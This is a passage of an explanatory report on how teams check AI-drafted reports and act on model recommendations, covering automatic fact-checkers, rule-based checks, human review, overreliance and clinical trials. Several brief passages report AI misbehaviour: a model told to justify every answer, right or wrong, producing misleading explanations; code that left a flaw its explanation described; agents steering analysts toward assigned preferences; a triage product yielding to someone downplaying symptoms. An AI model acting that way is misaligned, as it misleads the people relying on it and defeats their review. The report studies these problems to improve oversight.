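The study also suggests a test that needs no answer key. A team can give the checker both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The test misses a checker that accepts the false version and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

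### Judging claims against evidence

A checker that works from a document can catch an error that both models learned in training. The checker in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reads the whole report for context and runs several different searches. It summarises the documents it finds, then runs follow-up queries about details the summaries left out. If it still lacks enough evidence, it searches again. On claims from research reports, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, a 2024 method that compares claims with short search results.

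An automatic checker that searches for evidence can fail because the search misses the evidence or because the model misjudges it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by testing a small open model on 293 claims. In the first test, the system searched small collections that contained little besides the right evidence. One search method found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Yet the system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that it should have decided, and for 33 of them the model's input contained the complete evidence.

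Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the system had to search all of Wikipedia or large web archives, and repeated searches didn't recover the loss. Even with the small collections, repeated searches took two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain. Before adding more searches, a team should therefore check a sample of failures to see whether the right passage had reached the model.

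Larger models also have weaknesses as judges. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 624 pairs of claims and sources. No model was best at judging both whether a source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews research showing that models can accept claims that go beyond the cited passage, and tend to favour longer answers and their own output.

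Automatic checks also raise false alarms. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often marked a claim false just because it contained a rounded number, until the researchers changed the instructions. In the mutual fund study by Yadav and colleagues, descriptions of the data fields helped GPT-6.1 Sol catch more mislabelled figures, but the model also rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers. At that rate, a checker would flag about 265 of the 950 true claims in the earlier example instead of 48. Those answers came from deliberately ambiguous data, so the rate should be lower for ordinary prose.

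To keep models from favouring their own work, *ClaimDB* (2026) left OpenAI's models out of its panel of three judges. It also discarded any claim that at least one judge rejected. Using judges from a different developer does little about errors that models share. The discard rule suits researchers who have thousands of spare claims, but in a report it would remove too many true ones. If three independent judges each rejected 5% of true claims, together they would reject 14%.

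### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a test that an ordinary program applies the same way every time. For example, a program can match numbers to a database or look up references. It can also check that a quotation appears word for word in its source, that the parts of a table add up to the total, or that every name in an answer occurs in the data.

In Riasat's study, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to rank genes from a table and returned 20 identifiers per run that weren't in it. These identifiers recurred from run to run, so repeating the question would have made them look reliable. A program that compared them with the table would have caught every one, though it would have missed a real gene ranked in the wrong place.

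Rules that override a model's verdict can do harm. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, a model checked the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. It correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule required at least one supporting passage for that verdict. There was none, so the system changed the verdict to "not enough information" rather than rejecting the claim. On a set of real-world claims, such rules lowered the system's accuracy by six points, to 65%. It would be safer to have a person review claims with this kind of mismatch.

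### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof checking is the strictest form of checking by fixed rules. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof in a language precise enough for a program to check. A small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the stated assumptions or earlier results. If a language model produces 99 faulty proofs and then a valid one, the program rejects the 99 and accepts the last. Readers don't need to know how reliable the model is, because they rely almost entirely on the checker.

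When a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the report's claim and that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. For example, suppose a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points. Lean could verify that an answer with probability p of being right has a positive expected score when p > L/(1 + L), but it couldn't determine the right penalty L for a false figure in a budget report.

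This check has no error rate comparable to those of the other checks, apart from possible bugs in the core program. How often a model can find a proof varies. The method works well for mathematics and for software with precisely stated requirements, but it cannot establish that Italy's economy grew by 1.1%.

### Wrong evidence and missing facts

A checker that judges the evidence correctly can still pass a false claim if the evidence is wrong. Huang and colleagues note that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The checker in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) therefore looks for its own evidence instead of relying on the report's citations, and labels each claim "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown". This helps when a better source exists, but if Istat's current estimate is mistaken, no search will find the figure that Istat will publish next year. The report should therefore give the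 date of the estimate.

Checking claims one at a time also can't detect omissions. For example, a summary of Istat's March 2026 release might leave out the fall in investment. A partial remedy is to split the source into claims and list those the draft omits. The list will be long, so it helps to restrict it to the source's main findings, revisions and stated limitations. An editor then has to decide which omissions matter.

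Misleading emphasis is even harder to check automatically. A headline about a small upward revision can be true and still give the wrong impression if a fall in investment appears only in the last paragraph. A model can point out the contrast, but there is no reference answer for how prominent each fact should be.

### When to write from the sources instead

Many guides recommend automatic checks, but few have tested them in the work they are meant for. Heydari and Alavi's 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found that output verification was among the most common recommendations in its field, but only 5 of its 21 sources were empirical studies.

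Checking a single claim in a research report can also take hours, and one report may contain hundreds of claims, according to Huang and colleagues. They asked specialists with PhD-level expertise to check claims in their own fields and hid some test claims among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they assessed evidence that AI agents had found, so an automatic checker should show its evidence for every claim it flags.

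Suppose a writer with the sources open needs 10 minutes to write each claim, and a reviewer who has to find the source first needs 15 minutes to check one. Writing a 40-claim report from the sources takes 400 minutes, and checking every claim in a model's draft takes 600. If the reviewer checks only the three or four claims that an automatic checker flags, the review takes 45 to 60 minutes.

The team gets that saving only if it can accept the errors the checker misses. With the rates in the earlier example, and no shared errors, a third of 40-claim reports would still contain at least one undetected error. That may be acceptable for an internal briefing. If every figure has to be right, as in a budget document, someone will have to open every source anyway, and it is quicker to write from the sources to begin with.

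## Human review that finds errors

After the automatic checks, a person usually reviews and approves the report. "Review" can mean reading the draft to see whether it sounds right, comparing each claim with its source, or redoing part of the work without looking at the model's version. These methods take very different amounts of time and catch different errors.

Suppose a model adds the UK's four quarterly growth rates for 1973 instead of compounding them, and reports 3.8% rather than 3.7%. A reviewer would have to redo the calculation to catch the mistake, because 3.8% looks plausible and all four quarterly rates match the Office for National Statistics figures.

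*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study in which 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of research papers, includes a more serious example. One AI reviewer opened a paper's code and found a bias in the computation. A scientist commented that no reviewer could have found it from the manuscript alone.

A reviewer who redoes a model's work can also be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study in which models and people extracted the same quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the cases where they disagreed, the model was right. When there is a mismatch, the reviewer should therefore go back to the source rather than simply overwrite the model's figure.

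### Whether people look at the evidence

Many respondents in a US survey of 1,503 people reported comparing AI output with other online sources (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Experiments give a better idea of what people actually do, and of how often they show overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

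Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes one such experiment on fact-checking, which Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) also published as *Show me the evidence*. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, along with an AI system's verdict of true or false on each claim and its stated certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

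Participants accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts and 73% of the right ones. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty, but neither kind significantly changed how often people accepted wrong verdicts. Most participants (64%) opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations made people less thorough, since 83% of those without one opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

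Far fewer people follow links to outside websites. In an August 2024 experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a model's answers. When an answer came with links, participants clicked at least one in only 22% to 28% of cases. They agreed with 78% of wrong answers that had neither links nor an explanation. Adding an explanation raised this to 83%, links lowered it to 68%, and both together left it almost unchanged at 77%. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong anyway.

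An explanation can also reveal an error. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation included populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed less often with explanations that contained contradictions like this.

The experiment closest to reviewing a report comes from Australia's national science agency. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. They had deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw only an explanation written by the same model. The error rates below are calculated from the published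 averages, so they are approximate.

| What the reviewer saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 19% | 16% |
| A model's explanation | 25 | 60% | 2% |

The explanations saved the most time, but people who relied on them missed more than half of the errors. This was a harsh test, because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check it. Warren and colleagues' explanations quoted evidence that readers could open, which may be why they did less harm. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were also more accurate than people with explanations. A sensible display would therefore show the passages first, with the full document one click away.

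Marking the uncertain parts of an answer does not necessarily help a reviewer find errors. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested several ways of showing uncertainty in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, with 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the model had answered wrongly. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and showing a confidence score for each step of the reasoning reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and often gave confidence scores that were too high, so better calibrated marks might work better.

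The wording of a warning matters too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

### Why attention fades

Fluent text gives a reviewer little reason to slow down. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from their evidence, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible. A model can easily produce statistics, so their presence is not a reliable sign of credibility.

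People also misjudge how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI agent to write short Python functions. Some functions had a defect that the automatic tests missed, and the researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only the basics. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Code differs from prose, but a reviewer whose draft has just passed an automatic check is in much the same position.

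Errors are harder to notice when they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people watching for a signal miss it more often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. If 1% of claims are wrong and each takes three minutes to check, a reviewer comes across one error every five hours on average. In most experiments, a third or half of the answers are wrong, which probably keeps people more alert than real reports do. But the participants are often paid volunteers with little at stake, and a professional reviewer may try harder.

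A visible failure restores reviewers' attention only briefly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task that had openly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but a single training session on AI errors is unlikely to keep reviewers alert for months.

A run of correct output can mislead experts as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

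Time pressure makes this worse. Regular AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues in interviews that they checked less when they were in a hurry. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research finding that people also defer more when a claim is hard to verify, so reviewers may skip the very claims that most need checking. Skimming looks efficient because timesheets record the reviewer's hours but not the harm from missed errors.

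Reviewers can lose the skill they need over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out decades ago that people who supervise a machine get less practice at the task they must take over when it fails. Among the programmers, the seven who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For statistical reports, this suggests choosing reviewers who know the statistics and having them write some reports themselves to stay in practice.

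### Ten hours of checking

A report with 200 claims takes ten hours to check at three minutes per claim. Few reviewers get ten hours, so someone has to decide which claims they will check. A claim is worth checking if

chance it is wrong × chance the reviewer would notice × harm in minutes > minutes to check it

If 2% of claims are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, spending three minutes checking a claim saves time on average when an error would waste more than about 190 minutes of someone's time. A wrong headline figure easily wastes that much, but a wrong middle initial usually doesn't.

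*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out a fuller version in which the reviewer also chooses how long to look. In its example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets out. Checking is then worth the time if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. A team would first have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that.

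For the report with 200 claims, the plan might look like this:

| Claims | Number | What the reviewer checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could change a decision or harm someone | 60 | All of them | 3 hours |
| Others flagged by the automatic checker | 20 | All of them | 1 hour |
| The rest | 120 | A random 40 | 2 hours |

This takes six hours instead of ten. The team can use the sample to judge whether to trust the remaining claims, but sampling corrects few of their errors. If the 120 claims contain three errors, a sample of 40 has a 29% chance of missing all three. If the sample contains no errors, the team can be 95% confident only that the 120 claims contain fewer than eight. The team should decide in advance what will lead it to check every claim, such as one harmful error in the sample. Checking the other 80 claims would then bring the total back to ten hours.

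Combining samples from similar reports makes them more informative. If reviewers check 400 claims across ten such reports and find no errors, that puts the error rate for the group below about 0.75%, assuming the reviewers missed nothing.

Sampling claims that the automatic checker passed is important because some kinds of error never trigger a flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the main US food assistance programme. Even when the simulated AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought only 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary reviews raised the number to 27.

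Someone other than the reviewer should draw the sample of documents to check, because busy reviewers may pick the short ones. In a 2024 pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated a manageable share of the AI-drafted notes, 356 of 7,545 (4.7%), and rated each error by how much harm it could do.

The choice of model also affects reviewers' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's output and 39.2% of the other's. On 200 claims, that difference would add almost an hour of work.

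### Setting up the review

A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the model's answer has something to compare it with. Researchers call this cognitive forcing when the software requires it. Warren and colleagues didn't test it themselves, but they cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which found that it can reduce overreliance. For a report, the reviewer could look up the ten most important figures before opening the draft. This takes half an hour at three minutes each, and it keeps the reviewer in practice at finding figures.

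Before checking the draft, the reviewer should also read the main sources and list what the report has to mention. Someone who works through the draft claim by claim can easily miss an omission, because nothing on the page looks wrong. AI reviewers have the same difficulty. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions.

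Planted errors can also measure how well human reviewers find mistakes. Suppose an editor puts 20 false claims into a draft and the reviewer finds 14, a detection rate of 70%. If the reviewer also finds 7 real errors, the draft probably had about 7 / 0.7 = 10, so about 3 remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from 46% to 88%, which would mean the draft had between 8 and 15 real errors. The editor needs to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before publication.

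Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on answers that a language model drew from databases. Checks based on fixed rules stopped every planted error of the kind they were built to catch, and checks that used a model's judgement stopped 70% to 90%. But the whole system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the language model itself had produced. An editor should therefore copy planted errors from real mistakes in earlier drafts, including outdated figures and missing qualifications.

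Telling reviewers what they missed may help them improve. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, and participants' confidence was no better calibrated afterwards. Since the effect of a visible failure faded quickly, planting a few errors in every report should work better than running a large test once a year.

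The person who drafted the report with the model shouldn't be its only reviewer. An indirect argument for this is that the drafter has already seen the model's answers and may have accepted its choice of sources, so it is too late for them to form an independent view. Adding reviewers can backfire, though, if each assumes that someone else has checked. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) reports that about a third of students did not verify AI output at all in team assignments, a much higher share than when they worked alone. Each group of claims should therefore have one named person responsible for checking it.

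The reviewer needs enough time and the power to reject the draft. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although fixing a defect also takes time. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment risked almost nothing by asking for more research. A reviewer whose rejection would delay a minister's speech is under much more pressure to approve. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires people who oversee AI systems to have the skills, training and authority to do so. In a reporting team, authority means that a rejection stops publication until someone fixes the claim, and that deadlines leave time for the fix.

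### When the reviewer only takes the blame

Critics argue that organisations often add a human reviewer to look safe. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call this *Humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing. They object that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety without specifying what the human does or achieves.

Having a human reviewer can also make the system's designers less accountable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends medicines that shouldn't be taken together. The nurse assigned to approve its advice is blamed for missing the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

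The criticism applies to many approval steps. An employee who has an hour to approve 200 claims gets 18 seconds for each, and approval at that speed does little to make the figures right. Irons and colleagues' fastest group took 25 seconds, with a short explanation already on the screen, and accepted about 60% of the wrong answers.

Human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a survey of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who review notes of their own appointments have a large advantage, since they remember what the patient said and can change the text themselves. A reviewer of a statistical report has to get independent knowledge of the facts from the sources.

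Clinicians don't accept whatever a model writes, either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients needed editing before clinicians sent them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, the notes showed no sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments. This is evidence that the physicians used their own judgement, but it doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors they caught.

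Good review takes some of the time the model saves. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note, and the savings from AI-drafted replies were inconsistent. An organisation that counts on the full saving has probably left no time for review.

The number of corrections isn't a reliable measure of whether a review works. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that a reviewer may make few edits because the draft is good or because nobody looked closely. Planting errors in the draft can distinguish the two, since an attentive reviewer will find most of them even when the rest of the draft is good.

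## Acting on a model's recommendation

A reviewer can check a figure against its source, but a recommendation usually has no source to check it against. Suppose a town council asks a model whether to replace an old school boiler this summer or next. Replacing it this summer would cost an extra €20,000, and a breakdown in winter would cost €100,000. If nothing else matters, the council should replace the boiler now when

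chance of a breakdown × 100,000 > 20,000

which means a chance above 20%.

The council can look up the price of a boiler, but the chance of a breakdown is a forecast, and the harm from a breakdown depends partly on what the council cares about. If the council counts a week of lost lessons as another €100,000 of harm, the threshold for replacing the boiler falls to 10%. At a 15% chance of a breakdown, this changes the right advice from "wait" to "replace", although no fact about the boiler has changed. A model's recommendation to wait depends on assumptions about the price, the chance of a breakdown and the harm, and may not include them.

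### Testing whether advice holds up

Even without a right answer, the council can see whether the advice survives changes that shouldn't matter. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, a paper from September 2026, built a set of tests on this idea. By "epistemic warrant" they mean the range of situations in which a recommendation has support. They estimate it for choices between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, in four steps:

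1. Ask the same question ten more times.
2. Ask about the same decision in other words. For example, swap the order of the options, or ask which is worse instead of which is better.
3. Ask about eight narrower cases, such as engineering students.
4. Ask about eight broader or related cases, such as high-school students.

Each recommendation falls into one of four categories, depending on the answers. The table's last two columns show how many of 100 everyday and professional questions fell into each category for the strongest and weakest of the seven models tested.

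| Category | What happened in the tests | What the user still has to settle | GPT-5.6 Sol | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Warrant | The advice changed on repetition or rewording | Whether there is any basis for the advice | 25 | 81 |
| Conditional | It changed in a narrower case | Which narrower case applies | 26 | 3 |
| Basic | It changed only in a broader or related case | Whether the decision reaches beyond the case described | 13 | 1 |
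| Strong | It never changed | Whether the model is simply wrong | 36 | 15 |

A quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations changed when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. The rule is strict because a single reversal counts as a change. A model that gives its less usual answer 5% of the time would still reverse at least once in ten repetitions 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). It therefore helps to look at the number of reversals as well as the category.

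A model can sensibly reverse its recommendation when two options are about equally good. The useful conclusion is then that the choice depends on something the question left out. The warrant category also depends on the model. When asked whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more in estimating a project's cost, GPT-5.4 mini gave an answer that earned Strong Warrant, while GPT-5.6 Sol's answer earned none.

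The tests are informative but rough. Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc looked for indirect evidence that the categories mean something. About 21 people answered each of the 100 questions, and they tended to agree more where a model's advice had held up better. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six models, and weak for Llama 3.1 8B. Experts had also sorted a separate set of 40 questions into the categories in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's results matched the experts' category 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano's 30%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

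Asking a model how sure it is doesn't replace repeating and rewording the question. When asked whether a musician should prefer selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, GPT-5.4 mini reported 100% confidence in its answer, then reversed it both when the question was repeated and when it was reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence when choosing between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, but its answer never changed.

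### Steady advice can be wrong

Vardi and Sedoc point out that a model that always gives the same answer would be rated Strong Warrant for everything. The models in Riasat's March 2026 gene study behaved similarly, repeating their lists almost exactly whether the lists were right or wrong.

In one version, the models had to pick the top 20 genes from a borderline group, as a standard statistical program had done with the same table. Gemini 3's list matched the program's exactly. Based on the published overlap scores, GPT-5.2 matched about 5 of the program's 20 genes, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched none.

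Consistency under rewording didn't separate good answers from bad ones either. Riasat compared a prompt that put more emphasis on statistical significance with one that put more on effect size. Gemini 3, which did best on the borderline task, gave two lists that shared only about 3 of 20 genes. GPT-5.2's lists shared about 17, and Claude Opus 4.5, which got nothing right, gave identical lists. The change in Gemini's list may have been justified, since the two prompts arguably asked for slightly different things.

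The study covers one dataset and models that are now about a year old, so its results don't help in choosing a model. But it shows that a model can give the same advice when a question is repeated or reworded and still be wrong.

### When past decisions shape the data

Some bad advice comes from misreading records. Suppose the council's records show that its oldest boilers rarely break down, perhaps because engineers service them twice as often. A model that concluded that old boilers need less attention would be recommending cuts to the servicing that keeps them running. This problem, called decision dependency, arises whenever earlier decisions affected the outcomes in the data.

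Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models notice it. One of their three settings is a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. To choose well, they need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody investigates. In symbols, they need

E[Y(0) | X] rather than E[Y | X]

where X is what the records say about the child, Y is whether another report followed, and Y(0) is whether one would have followed without an investigation.

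The risk seen in past records can be much lower than the risk if nobody investigates. For example, suppose 100 similar reports each carry a 40% risk of another report if nobody investigates, and staff investigate 80 of them, cutting the risk for those children to 10%. The records would then contain 8 new reports among the 80 and 8 among the other 20, or 16% overall. A prediction based on all 100 would rank these children below an uninvestigated group with a 20% risk. Staff who followed it would stop investigating the children whom investigation had helped most.

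The simplest fix is to use only the 20 reports that nobody investigated, which gives the right figure of 40%. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the staff's choice and the outcome. If staff chose not to investigate those 20 because of something reassuring they heard on the phone, the figure will be too low. The method also requires enough similar cases that nobody investigated.

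In August and September 2026, Zhang and Coston asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and job training. Each model received each version of the request 30 times. The table shows how often the code handled the problem properly when the request described the data but didn't explain how past decisions had affected it.

| Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
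|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 2% | 78% |

The models did best on the job-training data, possibly because the data come from a well-known study that researchers often use to discuss this problem. When the request explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and what the predictions were for, the newer models were correct in 448 of 450 responses, while the older models were correct in only about half.

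The newer models can usually solve the problem, but they often don't apply the solution unless someone describes the situation. Many responses explained the problem correctly but left it in the code, including 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses when the request gave no explanation. Most of those responses warned that the code didn't predict what would happen without an investigation, but a hurried reader could easily assume from a good explanation that the model had fixed the problem.

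Another model graded the responses, and nobody ran the code, although one researcher checked samples of the grades and agreed with nearly all of them. An expert in charge may not catch such a choice either. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, who gave expert analysts AI agents with randomly assigned preferences about things like which outcome to measure. The analysts followed their agent's preference in 86% of choices.

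### People and models deciding together

Most of the randomised evidence on people who decide with a model comes from medicine, where experts can agree in advance on the right answer to a written case. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known early trial, from 2024, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases, with or without GPT-4. Access to the model made no measurable difference to how well they did, although GPT-4 did much better by itself. The table lists that trial and three later ones. Their scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

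| Trial | Person without the model | Person with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: 50 physicians, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*: 70 clinicians, custom GPT | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Rheumatology trial: 68 medical students, ChatGPT-4o | 32% | 78% | Below 78% |
| Bean and colleagues: 1,298 members of the public, three models | Better than with the model | Below 35% | 95% |

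The worst result came from a study of the general public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave UK adults ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without a model. Most people in every group chose the wrong course of action, at about the same rate with or without a model.

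When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but in conversations with participants they did so only about 69% of the time, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 conditions per conversation, with about a third correct. The conditions participants finally listed were correct only slightly more often, so participants had little ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

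These were 2024 models, and newer ones may ask better questions, but we couldn't determine that from exam scores. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Tests with simulated patients in place of the participants didn't predict the failures either.

A user can also mislead a model by adding someone else's opinion. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports on 960 responses from a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of all emergency cases. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change when the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms, and most changes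 were towards less urgent care.

### Why a better model may add little

Clinicians know what information matters, so they should lose less of it than the public does. They still have to decide what to do when the model disagrees with them. Suppose a clinician is right in 75% of cases and a model in 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 67.5% of cases and both are wrong in 2.5%. In the other 30%, only one is right, and three times out of four it is the model.

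A clinician who always keeps their own answer stays at 75% accuracy, however good the model is. One who tosses a coin at every disagreement reaches 82.5%, and one who always follows the model reaches 90%. To do better than the model alone, the clinician has to resolve more than three quarters of the disagreements correctly, which is hard when the model's wrong answers sound as convincing as its right ones.

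Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians in their trial had stuck to their first impressions, dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts. These explanations are plausible, but the trial didn't test them.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the clinician and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then summarized where they agreed and differed, commenting on each point. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using ordinary resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant. The model itself scored 90%, and neither group that worked with it beat that score or fell clearly short of it.

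Other trials are more favourable. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with ChatGPT-4o found the correct diagnosis more than twice as often as students without it, and they also did better than the model alone. A person and a model can therefore do better together than either does alone, even when the person is a beginner. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial that tested 92 physicians on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

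Experienced doctors can also benefit from a model's suggestions. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) reports that after seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions, 15 senior orthopaedic physicians improved their diagnostic accuracy from 59% to 83%, and 27 less senior ones improved from 42% to 69%. All of them judged the same 40 cases twice, with no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. But a second look alone would probably not add 24 points or more on rare diseases.

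The form of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a radiology experiment in which a model's standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Both gains were small enough to be due to chance.

Together, the trials suggest that a model helps most when the user has much less relevant knowledge than the model and can describe the case fully. The trials used written cases and mostly models that developers have since replaced, so the sizes of the gains will have changed. An organisation that wants to know whether a model improves its decisions has to test its own staff with the model, because the model's score alone doesn't measure that.

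### Forecasts, where the answer arrives

Models have made some of their clearest progress as advisers in forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which professional forecasters and bots built on language models assign probabilities to the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

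Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported in December that a team of ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of −0.26 is roughly what the bots would get for saying 89.8% when the professionals said 90%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20, which is like saying 74% instead of 90%.

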